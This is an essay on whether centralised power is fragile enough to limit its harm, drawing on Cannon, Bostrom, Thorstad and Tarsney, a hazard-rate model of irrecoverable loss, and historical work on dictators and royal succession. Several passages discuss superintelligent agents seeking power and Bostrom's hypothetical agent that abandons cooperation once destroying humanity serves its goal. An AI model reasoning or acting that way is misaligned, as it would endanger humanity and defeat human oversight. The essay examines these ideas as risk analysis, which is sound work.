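# Centralised and decentralised power in the long run: fragility against damage

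## What is the disagreement about centralised power?

Power is centralised when one person, group or body holds it over many people and nobody else can block or escape its decisions, as in absolute monarchies and one-party states. It is decentralised when many bodies hold it, act independently and check one another within a lasting arrangement, as in federations with elected parliaments and independent courts. People have argued for centuries about which governs better. A narrower question is whether centralised power tends to bring about its own end over time and, if it does, how reassuring that is.

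In *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving* (2021, updated January 2026), the American essayist Lincoln Cannon argues that humanity should deliberately spread power out. He imagines a critic who sees little need for this, because centralised power is fragile and lasts less well than decentralised power, so decentralised power will tend to win anyway. Cannon grants that there may be some truth in this, but answers that centralised power can do great damage in a short time, and that humanity cannot endure unlimited damage.

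So the two of them could agree entirely on how long tyrannies last. They would still disagree about whether the end comes soon enough.

### Cannon's argument in three steps

Cannon is thinking of superintelligence, a mind (probably an artificial one) far more capable than any human, but his definitions are broad enough to include kings. He defines an "intelligence" as anything, conscious or not, that has a goal and some power to achieve it in varied circumstances. It pursues its final goals for their own sake, and its instrumental goals only as long as they help it achieve the final ones.

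He begins by claiming that you generally can't work out an agent's final goals from how capable it is. This is a weaker version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2015) gives two reasons for the weaker version. A simple mind cannot hold a very complex goal, and some goals undermine whoever has them. For example, Cannon remarks that a mind with an urgent desire to annihilate its environment might not remain intelligent for long. This is a small-scale version of the fragility objection, and it has the same gap, because the mind's downfall does not help the environment.

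The claim is weaker when applied to human rulers. Bostrom himself describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The subjects of a new king can guess that he will want wealth, safety and probably an heir, but not how far he will go to get them.

Cannon next claims that all agents need resources, whatever else they want. If an agent can get resources without anyone's help or permission, outsiders have little basis for saying whether it will harm others along the way. An agent that needs help has to plan to meet other people's conditions, which makes it more predictable and, to that extent, more trustworthy. Cannon concludes that we should decentralise power so that powerful agents continue to need cooperation.

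The claim about resources has drawn the most scrutiny, though in a stronger form than Cannon's. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by every available means. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. An agent can also want some power without wanting permanent control over humanity. Thorstad is attacking the argument that AI systems will seek power to a catastrophic degree. Cannon claims only that an agent who needs nobody *may* do harm, so his argument survives. But the objection does rule out inferring that an agent is probably murderous because it is unpredictable.

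In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) treats power, roughly, as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about or make more or less likely. He asks whether an agent with randomly drawn goals would choose the more powerful of two positions. Sometimes it would, but many positions can't be ranked without knowing something about the agent's goals. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes dismal wants the power to make a few good ones more likely. The prediction that agents will seek power is strongest when near-absolute power is within reach, because that suits almost any goal. The prediction is relatively uninformative in a world of many powers, where trying to gain more is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

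This is compatible with Cannon's view that the agent with many neighbours is the predictable one, though the two seem opposed at first, because Tarsney's argument is about taking power and Cannon's worry is about how it is used. On Tarsney's assumptions, most agents would accept absolute power if it were easy enough to get, but this doesn't show what they would do once they had it. Cannon has to base the predictability of an agent with neighbours on the conditions those neighbours impose.

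Those conditions need to last, because needing other people's cooperation restrains the powerful only while they need it. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which behaves well because doing so produces more digits. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it stops cooperating at once. Similarly, a president who obeys the courts only because they can stop him would have no reason to obey if they no longer could. This is why the word "lasts" belongs in the definition of decentralised power.

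Cannon also considers the objection that agents with limited power can still behave immorally. He replies that morality is essentially cooperation, so whatever cultivates cooperation cultivates morality. This seems too simple, because the members of a price-fixing cartel cooperate with one another at their customers' expense. Having to cooperate protects the people whose cooperation you need, but people with nothing to offer or withhold can be left unprotected.

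### What counts as centralised

The word "centralised" combines four things that can vary separately: how many people decide, how many people they decide for, how much of life the decisions cover, and whether anyone can block the decisions or leave.

| | Switzerland | East Germany | A world government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Voters, two chambers of parliament, seven ministers of equal rank, 26 cantons | Around twenty members of the ruling party's Politburo | Anything from one dictator to billions of voters |
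| For how many | About 9 million | About 17 million | Everyone |
| Over how much of life | A good deal, divided among commune, canton and federation | Most of the economy, the press, schooling, travel | Could be narrow or total |
| Can anyone block or leave? | Both | For most people neither, once the Berlin Wall stood | Blocking depends on its constitution; there is nowhere to go |

East Germany was effectively a one-party state. Its population was only about twice Switzerland's, so size explains little of the difference between them. The Swiss government also makes demands on people, including compulsory health insurance and military service for men. The big difference, shown in the bottom row, is that Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a new federal law if they collect 50,000 signatures in time, and those who lose the vote can move to France. East Germans had no such vote, and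 border guards shot people who tried to leave.

World government is hard to classify as centralised or decentralised. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Either a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one. A republic with working courts and elections would not be centralised in the full sense, because people could block its decisions, but they could not leave it.

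That matters most when things go wrong. Among many states, Bostrom notes, a badly run one may lose ground to its competitors, or other states may invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may filter in, and reformers can point to a better-governed country as a model. None of this operates when the bad government is the only one: "All the eggs are in one basket." (Bostrom is no enemy of the idea. He thinks a good singleton could prevent arms races, and could keep varied societies within itself as insurance.)

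A third objection to Cannon is that removing a central power can produce tribalism, and with it more war. He replies that this is fragmentation, which he distinguishes from decentralisation. Power fragments when it splits among rivals with no arrangement between them, and each fragment may itself be thoroughly centralised. If a country falls to twenty warlords, for example, nobody rules the whole of it, but a farmer in one of the valleys still lives under a warlord he cannot block or escape.

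Cannon instead wants what he calls formal decentralisation. *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton* (Cannon, 2024) gives as examples the separation of powers among the branches of the US government and the division of authority between the federal government and the states. He would keep the rule of law and regulation, and he explicitly rejects both anarchy and the passive kind of libertarianism that gives law only a marginal role.

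The distinction between decentralisation and fragmentation is real, but it can be abused. Anyone who favours decentralisation can relabel each failure as fragmentation after the event, so that no failure counts against decentralisation. Avoiding this requires checking beforehand whether the separate bodies share rules that they obey even when a ruling goes against them.

### Ruler, regime, state and form

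"Centralised power is fragile" also doesn't specify what breaks. It could be the ruler, who dies or loses office; the regime, meaning the group and the rules that decide who governs; or the state, meaning the political unit with its territory and institutions. It could also be centralised rule as a form of government, which might disappear from a country altogether or return under new rulers.

Political scientists have had trouble distinguishing a change of leader from the end of a regime. When assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to end his regime, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, classified the autocratic regimes of 1946 to 2010 so that researchers could tell such cases apart from real breakdowns. They found that researchers who treat every change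 of leader as a change of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, while those who count a regime as finished only when democracy replaces it overestimate its survival by 100 percent.

Russia shows that centralised power can return after the ruler, the regime and the state have all fallen. Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917 and his brother declined the throne, so the ruler and the dynastic regime were gone within two days. A provisional government proclaimed a republic in September and lost power to the Bolsheviks in November. An elected Constituent Assembly met in January 1918, but the Bolsheviks, who held 183 of its 767 seats, dissolved it the next day. The empire also broke up. Finland, Poland and the Baltic countries became independent, and in 1922 the Bolsheviks founded the Soviet Union on much of the remaining territory. By then theirs was the only legal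 party, and a small group was again making decisions that nobody else could block.

Centralised rule in Russia did lapse in 1917, but it came back. The provisional government shared authority with councils of workers and soldiers for nearly eight months, until the Bolsheviks seized power and a civil war followed. Anyone who said in March that decentralised power was winning would soon have been wrong.

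Centralised power may outlast the regimes that build it partly because new rulers inherit its administrative machinery. Alexis de Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, argued that administrative centralisation was a product of the French monarchy, and the only part of its political constitution to survive the Revolution, because nothing else could adapt to the new society. Under the old kings, a royal council and its provincial agents, the intendants, had already taken over most of the work of managing taxes, militia service, roads and public order. The government chose each intendant and could dismiss him at any time. Nobles kept the title of governor but had very little part in governing. So the revolutionaries who removed the king found a country already used to taking orders from the centre. One country's history can't establish a general rule,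 but it does show how centralised administration can survive a change of rulers.

These points make the critic's position harder to defend than it looks. To show that decentralised power prevails in the long run, the critic needs evidence about centralised rule itself, and a long list of fallen tyrants is evidence only about individual rulers.

### Hazard rate and irrecoverable loss

A hazard rate is the chance that something which has lasted until now will end within the coming year. It is tiny for a healthy person of thirty and large for a person of ninety-five. If regimes face a steady hazard of 5 percent a year, they last twenty years on average, and about one in thirteen survives fifty years. If the hazard is 1 percent, they last a hundred years on average, and about 60 percent survive fifty. Real hazards are rarely so steady, and each level of power has its own. For example, a party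 can replace its leader every few years and go on governing for generations.

A fragile thing tends to break under shocks, and the harm grows faster than the shock, so a shock twice as hard does more than twice the damage. How long it lasts depends on how often shocks occur. A porcelain cup can survive for centuries on a museum shelf. A world government might likewise be as fragile as an ordinary dictatorship and still outlive it, because it would not face the foreign rivals on Bostrom's list. So even if centralised states have broken sooner than others in the past, that would not settle how long a centralised power without rivals would last.

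The total harm a power does depends on its yearly harm as well as how long it lasts, and one can combine the two in a single calculation. Irrecoverable loss makes that calculation difficult. A village that loses a harvest can plant again in spring, unless it has eaten its seed corn and nobody else has any. Wars and famines are irrecoverable for the people they kill, but the term here means damage from which humanity as a whole could not recover. The standard examples are extinction and permanent subjection.

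Even if every centralised power eventually falls, as the critic believes, one could still kill everyone before it does. Permanent subjection is incompatible with the critic's claim because it requires at least one centralised power that never falls. Bostrom thinks such a power is possible. He writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent any challenge from within.

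## Does a short life limit the total harm?

A short life does limit recoverable harm, the kind that people can repair or replace once the regime has gone. The total is the harm done each year multiplied by the number of years. A government that ruins 10,000 farms a year for twenty years ruins 200,000 farms, and if it falls after ten years it ruins half as many. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of how totalitarian regimes might last, likewise says that they could do more harm the longer they survive. But a government that ruins 100,000 farms a year and falls after five years ruins 500,000, more than the one that lasted twenty years.

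An irrecoverable loss, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so what matters is the chance that it happens at all, rather than how much harm accumulates each year. A regime that causes such a loss in its first year has done as much harm as one that causes it in its hundredth.

### A model with four numbers

Suppose a centralised regime is powerful enough for its decisions to threaten all of humanity. It ends at a rate of *h* a year (its hazard rate). When it ends, another centralised regime follows with probability *q*, and otherwise decentralised rule begins. The yearly chance of irrecoverable loss is *r* under centralised rule and *s* under decentralised rule. For simplicity, assume that all four numbers stay constant and that decentralised rule never gives way to centralised rule. Nobody has measured *r* or *s*, so the values below are illustrative.

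Medical statisticians use models of this type for patients who move between health, sickness and death. Ismam, a writer with an actuarial background, applied them to threats to humanity in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Death is an absorbing state in the medical models, meaning that nothing leaves it, and irrecoverable loss is the equivalent here.

Suppose a single regime falls at rate *h* and irrecoverable loss occurs at rate *r*. If the two events are independent and their rates are constant, the chance that loss comes first is *r* / (*r* + *h*). The textbook chapter *Multiple Independent Poisson Processes* gives an intuitive reason. Over a long period of *T* years, two processes with these rates would produce about *rT* and *hT* events, so the first would account for a fraction *r* / (*r* + *h*) of the total. If *r* is 0.5% a year and *h* is 5%, loss comes before the regime falls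 one time in eleven.

Successors make it worse. Let *P* be the chance of irrecoverable loss before centralised rule ends for good. The first regime causes the loss with probability *r* / (*r* + *h*). If it falls instead, then with probability *q* a new centralised regime takes over and everyone is back where they started, facing the same chance *P* again:

*P* = *r* / (*r* + *h*) + [*h* / (*r* + *h*)] × *q* × *P*

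Multiplying through by (*r* + *h*) and collecting the terms in *P* gives

*P* = *r* / (*r* + *h*(1 − *q*))

The quantity *h*(1 − *q*) is the rate at which centralised rule ends for good, rather than passing to a new regime. If half of all fallen regimes have centralised successors, a 5% hazard rate for regimes means a 2.5% hazard rate for centralised rule, and *P* rises from one in eleven to one in six.

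If nine in ten fallen regimes have centralised successors, *P* is 50%, the same as for a single regime with a hazard rate of 0.5% and no centralised successor. In both cases centralised rule would last 200 years on average if no irrecoverable loss cut it short, and the danger is the same whether one dynasty or ten juntas rule for those years.

The formula also illustrates Cannon's claim that centralised power can do great damage in a short time. With *r* raised to 5%, *h* still at 5% and no centralised successor, the regime lasts ten years on average and has an even chance of ending in irrecoverable loss.

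### Five hundred years

*P* leaves out what happens after decentralised rule begins, and decentralised rule has its own dangers. A fair comparison has to cover the same stretch of time from each starting point.

If rule is decentralised at the start, the chance of avoiding irrecoverable loss for *T* years is exp(−*sT*), where exp is the exponential function. If *s* is 0.05% a year and *T* is 500 years, that chance is exp(−0.25), or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of loss.

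For a centralised start, write *x* for *h*(1 − *q*). The chance of getting through *T* years without irrecoverable loss is then

exp(−(*r* + *x*)*T*) + [*x* / (*r* + *x* − *s*)] × [exp(−*sT*) − exp(−(*r* + *x*)*T*)]

The first term covers histories in which centralised rule is still in place at the end. The second sums over every time at which decentralised rule could have begun, counting only histories with no loss before or since. For example, if *r* = 0.005, *h* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.5, then *x* is 0.025. The first term is about three in ten million and the second is 0.025 / 0.0295 × 0.7788 = 0.66, so the chance of loss is 34%.

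| Start (*s* = 0.05% throughout) | *r* | *h* | *q* | Loss before centralised rule ends for good | Loss within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | – | – | – | – | 22% |
| Centralised, fragile, no centralised successor | 0.5% | 5% | 0 | 9% | 29% |
| Centralised, fragile, successor half the time | 0.5% | 5% | ½ | 17% | 34% |
| Centralised, durable, successor half the time | 0.5% | 0.5% | ½ | 67% | 71% |

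The second row gives the critic some support. In this example, centralised rule is ten times as dangerous per year as decentralised rule, but starting under it raises the total only from 22% to 29% because it soon ends. The last row confirms that this result depends heavily on fragility, since cutting the hazard rate to a tenth more than doubles the total.

But the third row supports Cannon. In that case, centralised rule lasts 33 years on average, and those years account for about half of the danger over the full 500 years. A reformer who waited for the regime to fall on its own would accept a one-in-six chance of irrecoverable loss in the meantime.

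All of these figures assume that decentralised rule is permanent once established. If centralised rule is the more dangerous kind, a relapse into it raises every total. For example, if decentralised rule gives way to centralised rule at 0.5% a year, with the other numbers as in the third row, the total rises from 34% to 51% for a centralised start and from 22% to 43% for a decentralised start. If centralised rule is the safer kind, relapse lowers the totals.

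### When the power that falls was the safer one

If *r* equals *s*, the total is 22% whatever the values of *h* and *q*, because moving from one kind of rule to the other doesn't change the risk. If *r* is instead 0.01% a year, which is below *s*, and *q* stays at one half, the total is 21% with a hazard rate of 5% and 12% with a hazard rate of 0.5%. Fragility raises the total in this case because it moves people sooner to the more dangerous arrangement. It lowers the total only if the power that falls was the more dangerous of the two.

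The chance of loss before centralised rule ends for good, *P*, is 0.4% for the fragile regime and 4% for the durable one. The durable regime's *P* is higher only because it is in charge for longer, during years that would have been more dangerous under the alternative. Comparing the regimes on *P* alone therefore makes the durable one look worse than it is.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that a single world order, with global institutions able to settle disputes between states, would make human extinction less likely. Great powers would be less likely to fight and would have less reason to race one another to build dangerous weapons, and it would be easier to organise a common response to a pandemic or an asteroid. They concede that if such an order collapsed after a few centuries, it might not bring the lasting fall in risk they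 hope for, so their argument requires it to be stable as well as safe.

Their argument doesn't quite show that *r* is below *s*, because their world system of governance, like Bostrom's singleton, need not be centralised. It could range from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state with a monopoly on force. One version they discuss, from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons. That version belongs on the decentralised side of the model, where it would lower *s*.

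The other reason is that Jebari and Adler count only extinction, while irrecoverable loss also includes permanent subjection. In the reversed example, the 500-year total is lowest, at 5%, if the centralised power never ends. Yet if nobody could ever block or escape that power's decisions, its subjects would already have suffered one of the losses the model should count. So a world state can have a low *r* only if it is unlikely to kill everyone and also unlikely to make itself impossible to remove.

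### What one would have to know

Historians and political scientists can say something about *h* and *q*, because many regimes have ended and most of them had successors. There is no comparable record for *r* and *s*. Humanity has never suffered an irrecoverable loss, and its survival so far is weak evidence about recent weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that past disasters, which caused enormous losses but not extinction, do not show whether people would recover from the next one.

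Estimates of the total danger are judgements. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that risk stayed constant, they calculate, it would reach 84% over a thousand years. One in six per century is about 0.18% a year, which lies between the 0.05% and the 0.5% in the table. Ord's estimate doesn't help to separate *r* from *s*, because the world he is judging contains both centralised and decentralised states, and some of the danger comes from the rivalry between them. Jebari and Adler mention the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. One could blame the one-party state, which hid the programme from its own citizens, or the arms race that motivated it.

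The answer also depends on whether *r* and *h* move together. Once *q* is fixed, *P* depends only on the ratio between them, so making a regime ten times as fragile and ten times as dangerous per year leaves *P* unchanged. *r* and *h* could well rise together, because a ruler who expects to be overthrown and probably killed has less to lose from a desperate gamble than one who expects to die of natural causes.

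Two hypothetical regimes illustrate how much this matters. Each is followed by another centralised regime half the time. One is fragile and reckless, with *h* at 5% and *r* at 0.5%, and the other is durable and cautious, with *h* at 0.5% and *r* at 0.05%. Both have a one-in-six chance of causing irrecoverable loss before centralised rule ends for good, but the total chance of such loss over 500 years is 34% for the reckless regime and 22% for the cautious one. Subjects of the cautious regime are never in more danger than they would be under decentralised rule.

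In the worst case, *h* can fall while *r* rises. For example, a technology that protects a ruler from revolt may also give him more dangerous weapons. Permanent subjection links the two rates by definition, because a regime reaches it when its own hazard rate drops to zero for good.

### Rates that vary

Real hazard rates are not constant, and they differ between regimes. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, examines the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord shows that such things need not grow stronger with age, because the pattern can appear even when each has a constant or slowly rising hazard rate, provided that the rates differ or are unknown. Those with high rates tend to end early, so the survivors are mostly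 those whose rates were low from the start.

Suppose half of all centralised regimes have a 9.5% chance of ending each year, and the other half have a 0.5% chance. After fifty years, about 99% of the surviving regimes will be the more durable kind, and the survivors' average annual risk of ending will have fallen from 5% to about 0.6%, even though no individual regime has become more durable.

Using the average hazard rate understates the risk. With *r* at 0.5% and no centralised successors, a regime with the average hazard rate of 5% has a 9% chance of causing irrecoverable loss. But the brittle half have a 5% chance and the durable half a 50% chance, so the average chance across the whole group is 27.5%, about three times as high. A few long-lived regimes can account for most of the danger, no matter how many others collapse within a decade.

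Uncertainty about *r*, by contrast, lowers the chance of irrecoverable loss. If a durable regime (*h* at 0.5%, *q* at one half) is equally likely to have an *r* of 0.1% or 0.9%, its chance of causing such a loss is 53%, compared with 67% if *r* is 0.5% for certain. A commenter on Ismam's post made essentially the same point, that turning an uncertain estimate into a fixed yearly rate exaggerates how fast the danger builds up.

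Rates can also change over time. In Ismam's demonstration, the risk from AI doubles every five years and the risk from climate change every ten. If *r* is growing like that, when a regime falls matters as well as how long it lasts. A dictatorship that ends before anyone has built the dangerous weapons exposes people to very little of the risk, while one that lasts another twenty years may expose them to most of it.

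The choice among such assumptions can affect the result more than anything else. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within a thousand years, using several models of how the hazard behaves. The median answers ranged from about 1% to about 49%, and nearly all of the spread came from the choice of model. The percentages above are no more reliable than these estimates. Some effects do keep the same direction when the model changes, such as the harm done by a centralised successor when centralised rule is the more dangerous kind.

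### Harms on different scales

Recoverable and irrecoverable harm are separate in the model, but anyone deciding which regime to oppose first has to compare them. A brutal regime might do ten units of recoverable harm a year but be unable to threaten humanity. A milder one might do one unit a year but run a careless weapons laboratory that gives it an *r* of 0.5%. Both have a hazard rate of 5%, and half the time their successor is also centralised.

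If we ignore what happens after centralised rule ends, the brutal regime and its successors do 400 units of harm on average. The milder line does 33 units and has a one-in-six chance of causing irrecoverable loss. The milder line is therefore worse if you think irrecoverable loss is worse than about 220 years under the brutal regime. Most people would probably say extinction is worse than that, although someone who cares mainly about people now alive might consider it much less bad than someone who counts all future generations.

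There are also different kinds of irrecoverable loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from a permanent loss of the capacity for civilisation and from a permanent loss of meaningful human control, and notes that they can overlap. Using a single *r* for all of them means counting them as equally bad. Anyone who considers a permanent dictatorship better or worse than extinction would need a separate rate for each.

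### When the collapse itself kills

So far we have assumed that a regime's fall does no harm in itself, which makes fragility look safer than it is. A ruler who is losing power may use his worst weapons, or lose control of them to someone who will. Let *c* be the chance that a regime's fall directly causes irrecoverable loss. In the formulas, *r* then becomes *r* + *hc*, and *h*(1 − *q*) becomes *h*(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*).

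With *c* at 10%, a high figure chosen to make the effect visible, the 500-year total for the fragile regimes in the third row of the table rises from 34% to 45%. The total for the durable regimes in the last row rises only from 71% to 74%, because they fall less often. The fragile regimes still have the lower total, but by a smaller margin. If centralised rule were only slightly more dangerous per year than decentralised rule, a dangerous collapse could easily add more danger than the change of government removed.

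*Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes state risks, which continue for as long as a situation lasts, from transition risks, which come all at once with a change from one situation to another. Both *r* and *s* are state risks. If a risky transition lowers the state risk, it is better to make it early, provided that going early doesn't make the transition itself more dangerous.

If a centralised successor takes over, though, people have faced the transition risk without lowering the state risk, and they will have to face it again. With *q* at one half, reaching decentralised rule takes two collapses on average. The best time for a collapse also depends on the regime's weapons. An early collapse is safer if the regime is adding to its arsenal every year, but if its officials are gradually dismantling the arsenal, it may be safer for the regime to last until they have finished.

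## Why might centralised power break down?

Critics who call centralised power fragile are predicting a high hazard rate, and they need a reason to expect one. Writers on economics, dictatorship, monarchy and world government have suggested several. These reasons concern different kinds of breakdown, such as the fall of a ruler whose regime survives or the ruin of an economy whose ruler stays in power.

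### Knowledge that doesn't reach the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody can run a whole economy well from one office, because the facts needed are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just come free. Such facts are useful only briefly, and only to someone free to act on them. A ministry can collect reports, but to turn them into statistics its clerks have to lump together things that differ in quality and location, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

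Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot". He also needs to know about events elsewhere, but he can learn enough from prices. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises and users economise or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know what happened.

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, extends the argument from economies to government in general. To tax and conscript people, officials first have to make them "legible", for example by imposing permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. The resulting records leave out the informal practices that everyone relies on. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers can almost halt production just by following the rules to the letter. Scott thinks the worst disasters happen only when four things combine: simplification of this kind, overconfidence in scientific planning,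 a state willing to impose the plan by force, and a society too weak to resist.

One of his cases is Tanzania, where President Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, by the economist Bradford DeLong (1999), reports that many families ended up on poor or unfamiliar soil, or too far from their fields to guard the crops, and that crowding encouraged cholera and livestock epidemics. The damage would have been worse if the state had been stronger and the farmers less good at fleeing, smuggling and dragging their feet.

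Hayek's opponents, led by Oskar Lange, replied that planners could set up internal procedures that mimic a market and then correct for side effects that a market ignores. Hayek answered that no planner could have a full inventory of the materials and tools available to even one plant manager. DeLong, who is no follower of Hayek, thinks economists of nearly every school now accept that Hayek won the argument.

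But winning that debate doesn't show that ignorant governments fall. Soviet collective farms were bad at farming, but they worked from Stalin's point of view because they let the state decide what peasants grew, hold down their wages and take much of the grain. Land registers and surnames leave out local knowledge, but they also make it easier to find a tax evader or a dissident, so a state can gain control over its people even as it understands them less well.

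It is also unclear which of Scott's four elements matters most. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his list to an account of wildfires that puts a committed arsonist alongside dry brush and strong winds, with authoritarian power as the arsonist. Scott partly agrees. He writes that the same faith in planning could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. He also denies that markets escape the problem, since firms standardise whatever it pays them to standardise, and in Cato Unbound's *Some Replies* (2010) he accepts that people may gain enormously even as knowledge is lost. If so, discarding local knowledge need not lead a central power to ruin, provided that others can make it stop.

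Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command *scientific* knowledge, which makes his argument less reassuring. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 while its citizens queued for ordinary household goods. A centralised state can therefore be very bad at distributing shoes but very good at building rockets, which are more likely to cause irrecoverable loss.

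### Frightened subjects and loyal aides

Rulers find it especially hard to learn what people think of them. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Ronald Wintrobe (1998) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every available prize for it, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argues that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his subjects worship him or are merely doing as they are told. They reveal less as they fear him more, so Wintrobe concludes that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as his power grows.

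In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled to support him. People jeered, and video of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

Ceaușescu's fate doesn't prove that repression makes rulers less secure on balance. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that it has two opposing effects. It hides discontent, but it also makes discontent cheaper to crush, because the security forces are already on the payroll. Their model has a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the ruler is popular. Both watch how the public behaves. People always cheer a popular ruler, and they sometimes cheer an unpopular one out of fear. If *a* is the chance that the ruler is popular and *f* is the chance that people would cheer him even if he were not,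 then the chance that a cheered ruler really is popular is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

After seeing the public's reaction, the ruler decides whether to mobilise his forces. Mobilising is costly but defeats any challenge. If he doesn't mobilise, the opposition decides whether to challenge him, and a challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular.

In the example in the table below, *a* is 30%, power is worth 1 to whoever holds it, and a challenge reduces the opposition's payoff by 0.3. The opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular.

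| | Mild repression | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | 81% | 46% | 32% |
| Cost to the ruler of mobilising | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| What happens after cheering | Nobody challenges him | He gambles, and falls 54% of the time | He mobilises and survives |

The mild ruler is safe because the opposition believes the cheering is sincere. The severe ruler doesn't believe it, but mobilising is worthwhile for him, so he does it every time. The moderate ruler would keep only 0.4 if he mobilised, so he takes a 46% chance of keeping everything. In this model, a ruler is in most danger at middling levels of repression, so Wintrobe's conclusion that more power means more insecurity doesn't hold for the most repressive rulers. Gehlbach and colleagues add that partly competitive elections can help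 the moderate ruler. If he allows enough real competition to make a victory believable, the opposition may leave him alone after he wins, even though some of his victories are due to fraud.

The model assumes that the security forces always obey and win. But Ceaușescu's army changed sides the day after his speech. So the severe ruler is probably less safe than the table suggests, though he may be safer than Wintrobe thought.

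Fear also affects whom a ruler hires. A capable adviser is useful, but he is also better at judging when a plot would succeed, so an insecure ruler may prefer a less capable one. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this trade-off. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two calls it a "toy model" that, like a classroom model of the atom, gives a rough idea of how things work but is little use for precise forecasts.

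In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, the problem reinforces itself. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but also makes losing power worse for him, presumably because a ruler who has jailed and killed his opponents can't expect to retire safely. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence. His decisions get worse, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop them.

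Bad decisions do not always bring down the regime that makes them. Chinese officials inflated their harvest figures before and during the famine of 1959–61, yet the Communist Party still governs. Mediocre aides may prolong a ruler's time in office, since they are less likely to overthrow him. In the earlier model, choosing loyalty over ability can lower *h* while raising *r*, the worst combination for everyone except the ruler.

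### The heir

Even a well-informed ruler with able, loyal aides will die. If he has named a successor, that person gains power when he dies and may not want to wait. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem. If the ruler names nobody, his supporters can expect a fight over the succession when he dies, and someone may start it early. A dying ruler can no longer promise to reward his supporters, so they have little reason to stay loyal.

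The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eases both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, so there is less reason to fight over the succession. The heir is also a generation younger than his father, so he can wait, whereas the ruler's brother, if nearly the same age, might never get his turn.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with two alternatives: election, usually by nobles choosing from a royal family, and agnatic seniority, in which the throne passes to the ruler's brothers before his sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

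| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Dividing the share of kings deposed by the average reign gives a rough yearly risk of being deposed. The risk was 0.7% under primogeniture, 4% under election and 6% under agnatic seniority. The danger from a king's own subjects was therefore at least five times as high under the other two succession rules as under primogeniture.

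Primogeniture may look safer only because kings who were already secure were able to impose it. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this by comparing different periods within the same state, controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the fate of the previous monarch. The hazard was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. Only 12 of the states changed their succession rule, so this test rests on less evidence than the raw figures, but it makes the simplest version of the objection unlikely.

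Agnatic seniority did worse than election, even though it normally identified the next king. An heir with little time to wait for the throne seems to have been more dangerous than having no clear heir. However, *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that in 27 European monarchies, a larger family protected a ruler against challenges from other nobles. Male relatives mainly reduced the risk of overthrow by outsiders, while female relatives also reduced the risk from within the family.

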